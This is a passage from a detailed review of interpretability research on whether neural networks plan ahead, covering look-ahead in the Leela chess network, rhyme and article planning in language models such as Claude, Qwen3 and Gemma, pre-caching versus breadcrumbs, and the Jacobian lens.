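The same pattern held across the dataset. Jenner and colleagues measured damage as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. They set a demanding baseline by picking, separately for each puzzle, the most damaging of the 61 other squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's landing square. Patching these squares lowered the log odds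 by 0.55 on average.

The opponent's landing square did not appear similarly important in its own right. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles for the patch to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

Information on h4 has to reach g6 to influence the knight move. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Its attention pattern is a grid of 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares, that control how much information each square takes from every other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest number was the one controlling the flow from the third move's landing square to the first's.

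Setting that single number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, roughly equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. This identifies a specific route from a future move to the present one, though in most puzzles the effect of cutting that route was smaller.

Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. Jenner and colleagues found that some of Leela's 360 attention heads have patterns resembling the legal moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the g6 puzzle, the rook heads could carry information from h4 about the squares a rook there would attack. To test this, the researchers used puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move. They blocked information leaving the third move's landing square,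 but only in heads that matched the piece making that move. They left open the connection back to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

### A probe for the move after next

The third line of evidence is a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, it assigns each square $y$ a probability of being the third move's landing square $t_3$:

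$$\Pr(t_3=y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big).$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations on the two squares, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece starts from. The landing-square probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, while the same probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reached only 15%. So the best move two turns ahead can be decoded from Leela's activations in these puzzles, and the probe's accuracy depends partly on what Leela learned in training.

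The probe's direction is less useful for controlling the model's behaviour. In Daniel Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner says that subtracting the direction often harms Leela's play, but that random changes to the activations can do similar harm. The team also had no way to make Leela choose a different move by adding a vector from the probe. Their best causal evidence comes from corrupting activations on particular squares and blocking the flow of information between them.

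That evidence is relevant to backward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, since damaging the information on h4 makes Leela less likely to choose g6, the move that prepares the mate. A stronger demonstration would replace one future move with another and show that Leela changed its first move to match. The effects also vary between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that they are often large where they occur, but that even the filtered dataset contains puzzles with almost no effect.

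### Five moves, seven moves and a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares the moves land on, giving each new square the next number and each repeated square the number it already had. The g6 puzzle is a 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on a different square.

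L12H12 is the most important head in puzzles with the pattern 112, but patching any single head has little effect in puzzles with the pattern 123, where all three landing squares differ. The fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in some longer puzzles and almost none in others. L12H12 sometimes moved information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's. It also responded to similar patterns whether they began at the first move or later in the line, which suggests that the network reuses the same mechanism. Another head, L12H17, was more active in lines that didn't end in checkmate.

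The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Cruz tested it on 2,200 puzzles selected with a looser filter and found that patching the move's landing square had a small effect. A probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is probably near the limit. Probes could also read the opponent's future moves with high accuracy, but patching the distinct landing squares of those moves showed no strong direct effect, so this is another case where it isn't clear that the model uses the information a probe can decode.

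Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they claimed that Leela looks ahead, not that it searches, which would involve comparing lines. Cruz looked for this comparison in 609 puzzles, filtered from four million, in which Leela was split between two first moves, each with a predictable continuation. Damaging the third-move square of one line often made the other line's first move more likely. Cruz reads this as evidence that Leela considers several sequences.

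The test can't establish that reading, though it is plausible. Probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one of two leading moves tends to raise the other's. The same result would appear if Leela scored each move separately and never compared the lines that follow them. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines independently when both had the 112 pattern.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in BT4, a newer Leela network. They broke its computations into sparse features and identified the 100 most influential for each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7.05%, and by 1.63% in positions where the network was confident. The network seems to compute its candidate moves largely in parallel.

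Jenner described a more direct test to Filan, using puzzles in which either of two first moves began a mating attack. Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when the team interfered with one, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the separate effects would suggest, as though the network represented that either attack was enough. The team tried this on only a few puzzles and never published it.

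### Solutions that the final layers discard

If Leela does look ahead, its final output doesn't always match the move that look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to the same network to see which move it ranked highest after every layer. In some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

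They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on these failures and found signs of look-ahead even though Leela played the wrong move. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and the single L12H12 connection had a larger effect than all the head's other connections together in 61.6% of puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

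The forgotten solutions usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety too strongly, so they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the rate when steering in random directions. The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so it did more than recover answers already present in earlier layers. Part of the gain may come from more aggressive play, which tends to work well in puzzles.

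These failures show that a represented future move is only one influence on the model's output. They don't show what kind of computation produced the representation, because a preference for safety could override a learned attacking pattern in the same way.

### Multi-move patterns without search

A commenter on Jenner's post offers a different explanation for the original findings, in which Leela recognises in the current position a very detailed pattern that spans several moves, and never works through the positions that would follow. On this view, Leela first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it plays the move too often. With more training it learns the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the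 check.

Such a network would also need to compute whether a rook could safely use h4. Patching h4 would therefore worsen its output, and the network would need a way to move information from h4 to g6. Heads that track how pieces move would help it check the conditions of many patterns. Because the filtered puzzles have one forced continuation, a probe might also recover the third move from the recognised pattern. All three lines of evidence fit this explanation as well as they fit look-ahead.

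The two readings imply different behaviour on unfamiliar combinations. A look-ahead procedure predicts a move, considers the resulting position, predicts the next move and evaluates the position at the end of the line. If it encoded how bishops move and how checks are blocked, it could find that a bishop blocks this mate even if the two had never appeared together in a training game. A pattern recogniser would need to have learned that exception.

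Jenner replies that pattern matching and look-ahead are ends of a spectrum. A network might recognise the mate only on h4, or more generally anywhere on the h-file, or more generally still for any rook mate. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle and thinks the attention heads are evidence of mechanisms shared across many positions. The commenter accepts that general circuits may exist but doubts that they amount to looking ahead. Cruz, who found some of the best evidence for reused mechanisms, also says that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

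One of BT4's mistakes suggests that learned associations remain important. Lin and colleagues studied a position in which White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which seemed irrelevant to the mate, the queen move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the network's feature for that pawn had almost the same effect. A reliable one-move search would have found the mate with or without the pawn. But this is only one position, and the same study found signs of look-ahead in another.

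### An experiment that could separate the readings

The commenter proposes training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to forced checkmate. The experimenter would remove one tactical motif from the checkmate examples but keep it in the move examples. The network would still learn to play the motif's moves, but without being taught that they end in mate. If it looks ahead, it could follow its own predicted moves and recognise the final position. If it depends on having seen the whole pattern labelled as mate, it should fail.

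Jenner expects a network to generalise correctly if the missing motif is very narrow, particularly when both predictions come from small output heads on one shared network, so success in that case would prove little. Removing a broad family of motifs, such as all back-rank mates, would make the test harder, as would having the two tasks share less computation. The experiment also requires control over the training data, so nobody can run it on Leela as it stands.

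In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another transformer, with 270 million parameters, to imitate Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. They first removed training positions with piece combinations that arise only through pawn promotion, such as three white queens. The network completely solved 54.7% of puzzles with these unfamiliar combinations, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. It did less well in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, and was weaker there than programs that search.

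The small drop on puzzles is evidence against memorisation of whole positions. It is weaker evidence about look-ahead, because the deletions removed combinations of pieces but not tactical motifs, and a familiar mating pattern can work just as well with an extra queen on the board.

### A placebo for a chess concept

Even a clear effect from an intervention can mislead us about what a network uses. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied absolute pins in another 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays without search. In an absolute pin, a piece can't legally move because that would expose its king to attack. A linear probe detected pins much better than probes given the raw board, an untrained network or random labels. Patching along the pin direction then changed the network's evaluation of the position. By the usual standards, the network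 seemed to represent and use pins.

The study then tested a placebo direction for a broader geometric fact, whether a king lines up with a piece that moves along lines, such as a rook or bishop. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but a change of the same size along it had a larger effect, so the earlier result was not specific to pins.

The choice of outcome caused a second problem. The network sorts its value predictions into buckets, and the patch often moved a prediction to a different bucket, but it rarely changed the recommended move when the study scored the available moves individually. The probe also worked best at a different layer from the patch, both in this network and in a 9-million-parameter version, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the one where it has the most influence.

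Jenner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring the odds of the correct move and by comparing h4 with the most influential other square. But h4 should also be important under the multi-move pattern reading. A closer placebo would be a square where no future move in the best line lands but that matters to the attack for another reason, such as a square from which a defender could block the mate. It would also help to report how often each intervention changes the move Leela plays.

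Attention heads need similar controls. *Fork around and find out, part 3: Interpreting the knight* (2026) examines a head in Maia-3, a small chess transformer, that looked like a detector of forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. Disabling the head lowered the logit of knight forks by 2.78 on average, while disabling any other head in its layer changed the logit by at most 0.14. But when a pawn made the same kind of fork, disabling the head raised the logit by only 0.10. Further tests showed that the head scored knight moves in general by quality and strongly suppressed pointless ones. Disabling it had a large effect on knight forks because they were especially good knight moves.

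L12H12's importance varies with the pattern of captures and is greatest when a checkmate is near, so it may respond to a family of mating attacks more than to future moves in general. Its effect in selected puzzles could therefore give the wrong idea of what it does. Testing it on quiet positions where the third move is equally predictable would be a good way to check.

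## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

Writing the second line of a rhyming couplet is a little like the knight sacrifice, because the line has to end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first line, and the words before it have to lead there sensibly. A language model could improvise, writing most of the line and then choosing a word that fits, or it could pick the rhyme first and write toward it.

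In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, plans rhymes in advance, though they had expected it to improvise. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely reply was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

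### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

To trace the computation, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that stands in for the model's MLPs. It represents the MLPs' computation with a small number of active features out of 30 million. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The strongest links form an attribution graph, or feature circuit.

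The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder reproduces the MLPs imperfectly and the method takes the attention patterns as given. So the researchers test each graph by turning features up or down in the original model. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In the carrot couplet, features at the word "it" activated features for its sound. These activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline, the token that marks the line break. The candidate features then strengthened features that raised the logit of "rabbit" just before the model wrote it.

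Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which helps explain the "like" in the middle of the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the comparison.

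In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end on the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally finished with "the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The inserted target overrode the rhyme scheme, since "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", and the rest of the line adapted to the target.

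This is evidence of both forward and backward planning, but it comes from selected examples. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment, and the follow-up work uses open models.

### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

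Hanna and Ameisen first tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a simpler task. A prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is" should lead to "an accountant", and the model can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" without some idea of the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose with model size and passed 80% at 14 billion parameters.

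Using a transcoder for each layer, the researchers found features for "accountant" active at the word "is", two tokens before the noun. Switching such features off made models that had correctly chosen "an" less likely to choose it. Multiplying the features by five in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", perhaps because "a" is the default and needs no plan.

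Planning features such as "accountant" act mostly through other features, including ones that promote the right article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature instead raises the logit of "an" directly because it happens to point in nearly the same direction as that token. When they boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed, which left only the direct effect, the benefit largely disappeared.

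A second task suggests that small models fail to plan even when they know the answer. Told that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, a small model may write "there are 1 dog". It can do the subtraction, but it doesn't use the result in time to choose the verb. The 4B and 8B models seem to be in between. They have planning features like those of the 14B model, but far fewer are active when the models wrongly choose "a".

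### Qwen3 fetches the rhyme late

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen3 models came closer to improvising them than to planning them. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and asked each model for a second. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The circuit shows little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Partway through, features that mark an approaching line ending activate. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring forward features for its sound, which then promote a word like "laid". When the researchers amplified the line-ending features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When the researchers suppressed these features, the models still wrote fluently but rarely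 rhymed.

The next experiment tested forward planning. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and boosted the features for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then rhymed with the new sound up to about 40% of the time. The intervention also changed the words in the middle of the second line.

But those changes didn't seem to prepare for the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines, then had the model fill it in while still steering it toward the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the altered wording.

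The exceptions were short phrases. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in the openings of children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fit, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word they had chosen, stayed coherent and adapted the wording around it.

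### Steering 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a method that takes less compute and doesn't need a transcoder. They tested 23 open models with 1B to 32B parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they built a steering vector from a model's activations at the ends of first lines, then added it at one token and one layer.

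Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered toward words like "pain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain" instead.

To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second line alone, deleted its last word and had the same model complete it. Without the first line, the input contains no word to rhyme with, so if the model still tends to supply the right sound, the remaining words must lead toward it. All the models supplied the right sound more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

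Steering also changed articles in answers to questions. Steering from "eye" toward "heart", for example, made models use "an" less and "a" more. In one question for Gemma 3 27B, someone has 7 keys and loses 4. Steering toward an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers supplied the word "is" without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. The effect was unusually large for this prompt. Across such questions, steering changed the number from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time.

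Steering at the newline was much less reliable, with a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 attend to both the last word and the newline. Copying just these heads' outputs from a steered run into a normal one reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attend to these positions throughout the second line but usually affect the prediction only near its end.

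### The handoff in Gemma 3 27B

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui looked for where in the network rhyme information moves to the line break. They compared 14 models from the Qwen3 (up to 32B), Gemma 3 (up to 27B) and Llama 3 (up to 70B) families.

In general text, linear probes trained to predict the token that a model would write one or more steps later became steadily less accurate with distance. At eight tokens, they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet probes at the newline predicted it far better than such guessing would. Probes therefore do not find this signal in text generally.

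The control can't show that the model has chosen a word, because the first line already narrows the possible endings. Hanna and Ameisen show how such predictability can mislead. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence about a new animal, and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the probe did fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. But when they replaced that token's activations in every layer with those from a story that led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

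In the couplets, Ma and Rui compared probes at the newline with probes at the first token of the second line. Probes at the newline were clearly more accurate in the largest model of each family. In Gemma 3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B, while in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama models it was indistinguishable from zero.

Activation patching showed which models use this information. One prompt contains the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A donor prompt is identical except that "fear" replaces "fright". Both prompts begin the second line with "and hoped that". The researchers copy the activation at one token and one layer from the donor run into the original run, then let the model finish the line.

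One such patch, at the word "fright" in layer 1, produced the line "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though the prompt still contains "fright". This isn't surprising, since changing a word's activation so early is much like changing the word itself.

Patching the newline is more informative because it leaves the activations at "fright" unchanged. In the early layers of Gemma 3 27B, patching the newline has almost no effect, while patching the last word works well. By around layer 30, information about the rhyme has reached the newline, and patching the last word no longer has much effect. At layer 33, patching the newline made an average of 63% of completions rhyme with the donor word across five pairs of prompts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Steering experiments, which used more data, showed the same shift from the last word to the newline. Steering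 at the newline succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40.

None of the other 13 models showed a handoff. Even when Ma and Rui patched the newline in all layers at once, these models switched to the donor's rhyme at most 7% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemma 3 27B. The rhyme is readable at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but both models still take it from the last word.

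The researchers then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attends to the last word. Patching any one head at the newline had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Patching the top five together shifted the rhyme in 46% of completions.

They ran a stricter test with path patching. They changed only the last word's activation, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The donor's rhyme appeared in 57% of the completions, about 90% of the 63% reached by replacing the whole newline activation. The five heads are in layers 28 and 30, where the handoff begins. Random sets of heads and the MLPs at the newline had no effect. The 90% figure is imprecise because the test used only five pairs of prompts.

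The copy at the newline can redirect the rhyme, but Gemma 3 27B can also plan and rhyme without it. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either of the two tokens, the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed only when they blocked both.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from where researchers intervened. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) set out to replicate the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt is a four-line poem that stops just before its last word, after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and added one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million for every intervention except the one at the prompt's final token, which raised it to 46%.

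The spike looks like the one in Claude but occurs immediately before the rhyme word. An intervention there controls the next token, and Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning excludes that case. Jacopin reports in a July 2026 correction that the newline has no causal effect in these two models.

| Study | Models | Does the newline control the rhyme? | Do earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
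| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in selected examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Not compared with the last word | Rarely, in short phrases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Strongly in two Gemma models | Yes, to some extent in all |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Only in Gemma 3 27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | No | Not tested |

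The two larger steering and patching studies agree about the newline. Ma and Rui found that only one of the models they tested uses it, but they didn't test Gemma 2, so their finding doesn't conflict with the result for Gemma 2 9B.

Another difference is that Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for whole words, while most of the open-model experiments changed a rhyme sound. A sound is less of a target because the first line supplies it and the model only has to carry it forward, whereas the model has to select a word like "rabbit", which isn't in the prompt. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two specific words, "night" and "light", they could shift the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Smaller models may plan a sound first and choose the word later.

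The conflict over backward planning is harder to resolve, since both studies included Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering toward the new rhyme while they tested whether the altered line made that rhyme more likely, and strong steering could hide a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so their test is more sensitive to the wording. But a model can also pass it with very local preparation. "Enduring sun and" makes "rain" likely even if the model chose that phrase only a few tokens earlier. Their positive result is therefore consistent with the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found, and it doesn't show that a model composed the whole line around its ending.

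Model size explains part of the pattern. Bigger models rhyme better, and within the Qwen3 family they plan more. But Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and Llama 3.1 70B doesn't, so something about architecture or training must matter too, though none of the studies identifies what.

### Stored for later, or useful already?

A state that helps with a later word may exist only because it helps with the current one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such states. In pre-caching, the model computes information that is useful later even if it is irrelevant to the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful at later positions too.

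Ordinary training can reward both. Suppose $\theta_i$ is the copy of the model's weights used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$. All the copies are equal in practice, and training adjusts the shared weights $\theta$ using the sum

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward a computation at one position for reducing errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed these terms in a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use what it computed at earlier positions, but training never rewards those computations for being useful later. The difference in performance between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching helps.

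The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. At each step the model receives a random number $x_n$, and must sometimes output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at step $n$ does not help with that step's answer, but an ordinary two-layer transformer computed it anyway and added up the stored values later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, this transformer's scaled error was 0.003. The myopic version's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero. This shows that transformers can learn to prepare information only for later use.

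Pre-caching made much less difference in ordinary text. With the architecture of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, normal training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training reached 3.40. A model that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. So the model kept most of the benefit of reading earlier positions even when training didn't reward those positions for helping later ones. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8B parameters, but they started those runs from normally trained models instead of training from scratch.

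Breadcrumbs can explain much of the couplet evidence. It is useful for a model to represent the sound of "stayed" when it reads the word, and attention heads can collect that information near the end of the next line. This explanation fits both the late-fetching circuit in Qwen3 and the models in which only the last word controls the rhyme.

The "accountant" feature counts as planning even though it also fits the breadcrumbs explanation. The noun determines whether the next word should be "an", so representing "accountant" early would help even a myopic model predict that word. Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what a state does, whereas pre-caching and breadcrumbs explain why training produced it. A state can shape the words leading up to a target because it is useful at each of them.

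The handoff in Gemma 3 27B is better evidence for pre-caching. At the newline, the model has to predict the first word of the second line, and knowing the rhyme sound usually doesn't help much with that. Gemma 2 9B, the other model that responds to steering at the newline, has a feature for words that rhyme with "night". The feature is also active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second, when no rhyme is due. This counts against the idea that the newline simply accumulates whatever came before it.

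The rhyme may still have some immediate use. In a Gemma 3 27B couplet that Maar and colleagues examined, steering changed the most likely second word of the line from "it" to "all", though it changed the overall probabilities only slightly. Myopic training could distinguish between the two explanations. If a myopic version of the model still copied the rhyme to the newline, the copy would have to be useful for predicting the next word. If the copy disappeared and the rhyming got worse, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned to store the rhyme for later during ordinary training.

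## Unspoken intermediate steps read with the Jacobian lens

In the couplet experiments, researchers designed their probes and patches to find a rhyme. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later, so researchers don't have to choose a target in advance. Anthropic researchers introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

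One of the researchers' prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8" without writing the word "spider", but the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

"Spider" is an intermediate step rather than a target, since the model isn't working toward it. But the Jacobian lens also picks up planned words and chosen strategies, which are closer to targets.

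### From an activation to a list of words

A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the stream at the end of the network, both at $t$ and at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each coordinate of the final stream moves for a small change in each coordinate of the earlier one. The lens uses its average:

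$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t'\ge t}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at the chosen layer and position, and $z_{t'}$ is the stream at the end of the network, at position $t'$. The mean runs over starting positions, over the same and later positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is one fixed matrix per layer, which researchers can then apply to any activation from that layer:

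$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$, called a lens vector, is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one prompt. In the question about legs, strengthening "spider" also makes "8" more likely, but in other texts it would make other words more likely. Across many contexts, the effect that persists is that the model becomes more likely to write "spider" itself.

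The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so using it means assuming that a middle layer already uses the same format as the last one. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, compares the two lenses on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24.

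The tuned lens also applies a linear map at each layer, but researchers train that map to match the model's final prediction. This makes it better at predicting the output and worse at showing how the model gets there. For a question whose hidden steps are "color", then "Mars", then "red", the Jacobian lens showed all three in order. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth.)

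Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The tuned lens learns what the final layer usually contains when an earlier layer contains "basketball", so it picks up whatever the model later computes from that concept. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny increase in "basketball", which is too small to cause much further computation.

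On six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate word, the Jacobian lens recovered that word more often than either alternative, even when the researchers averaged over only ten prompts. But its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it just shows the next token. The useful range in Sonnet 4.5 is roughly layers 38 to 92.

### Swapping two words

To test whether the model uses a word that the lens lists, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. With $v_s$ for the lens vector of the original word and $v_t$ for that of the replacement, they put both into a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute

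$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad \tilde h = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives how much of each of the two vectors to combine to get as close as possible to the activation $h$. These two amounts are the entries of $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them.

Suppose $v_s=(1,0,0)$, $v_t=(1,1,0)$ and the activation is $h=(6,1,3)$. Then $h$ contains 5 units of $v_s$ and 1 unit of $v_t$, plus a remainder of $(0,0,3)$. Swapping the two amounts gives 1 unit of $v_s$ and 5 of $v_t$, so the activation becomes $(6,5,3)$. The swap leaves the remainder unchanged, whereas patching the full vector would have replaced it too.

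A swap changes only a small part of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that are positively weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25. The point in J-space closest to each activation accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

### A planned rhyme and a chosen strategy

Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continues with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already lists "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the model's internal state, the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned final word therefore also influenced the word before it, as backward planning requires.

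Both endings rhyme with "night" and fit the couplet equally well, so the swap changed the choice of word without changing the rhyme sound. Steering had only partly achieved this in the Gemma models.

But the researchers applied the swap at every token, including the one just before "coming", so we can't tell whether the model relied on the plan at the line break or on a copy it made later in the line. The change they report is also only one word away from the rhyme and comes from a single couplet.

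The second example is a choice between A and B. The prompt contains a history of past choices that ends in A, and has two versions, one where the last outcome made the model happy and one where it made the model sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with one character. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the lens output includes "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions name both strategies, so repetition of words from the prompt doesn't explain the difference.

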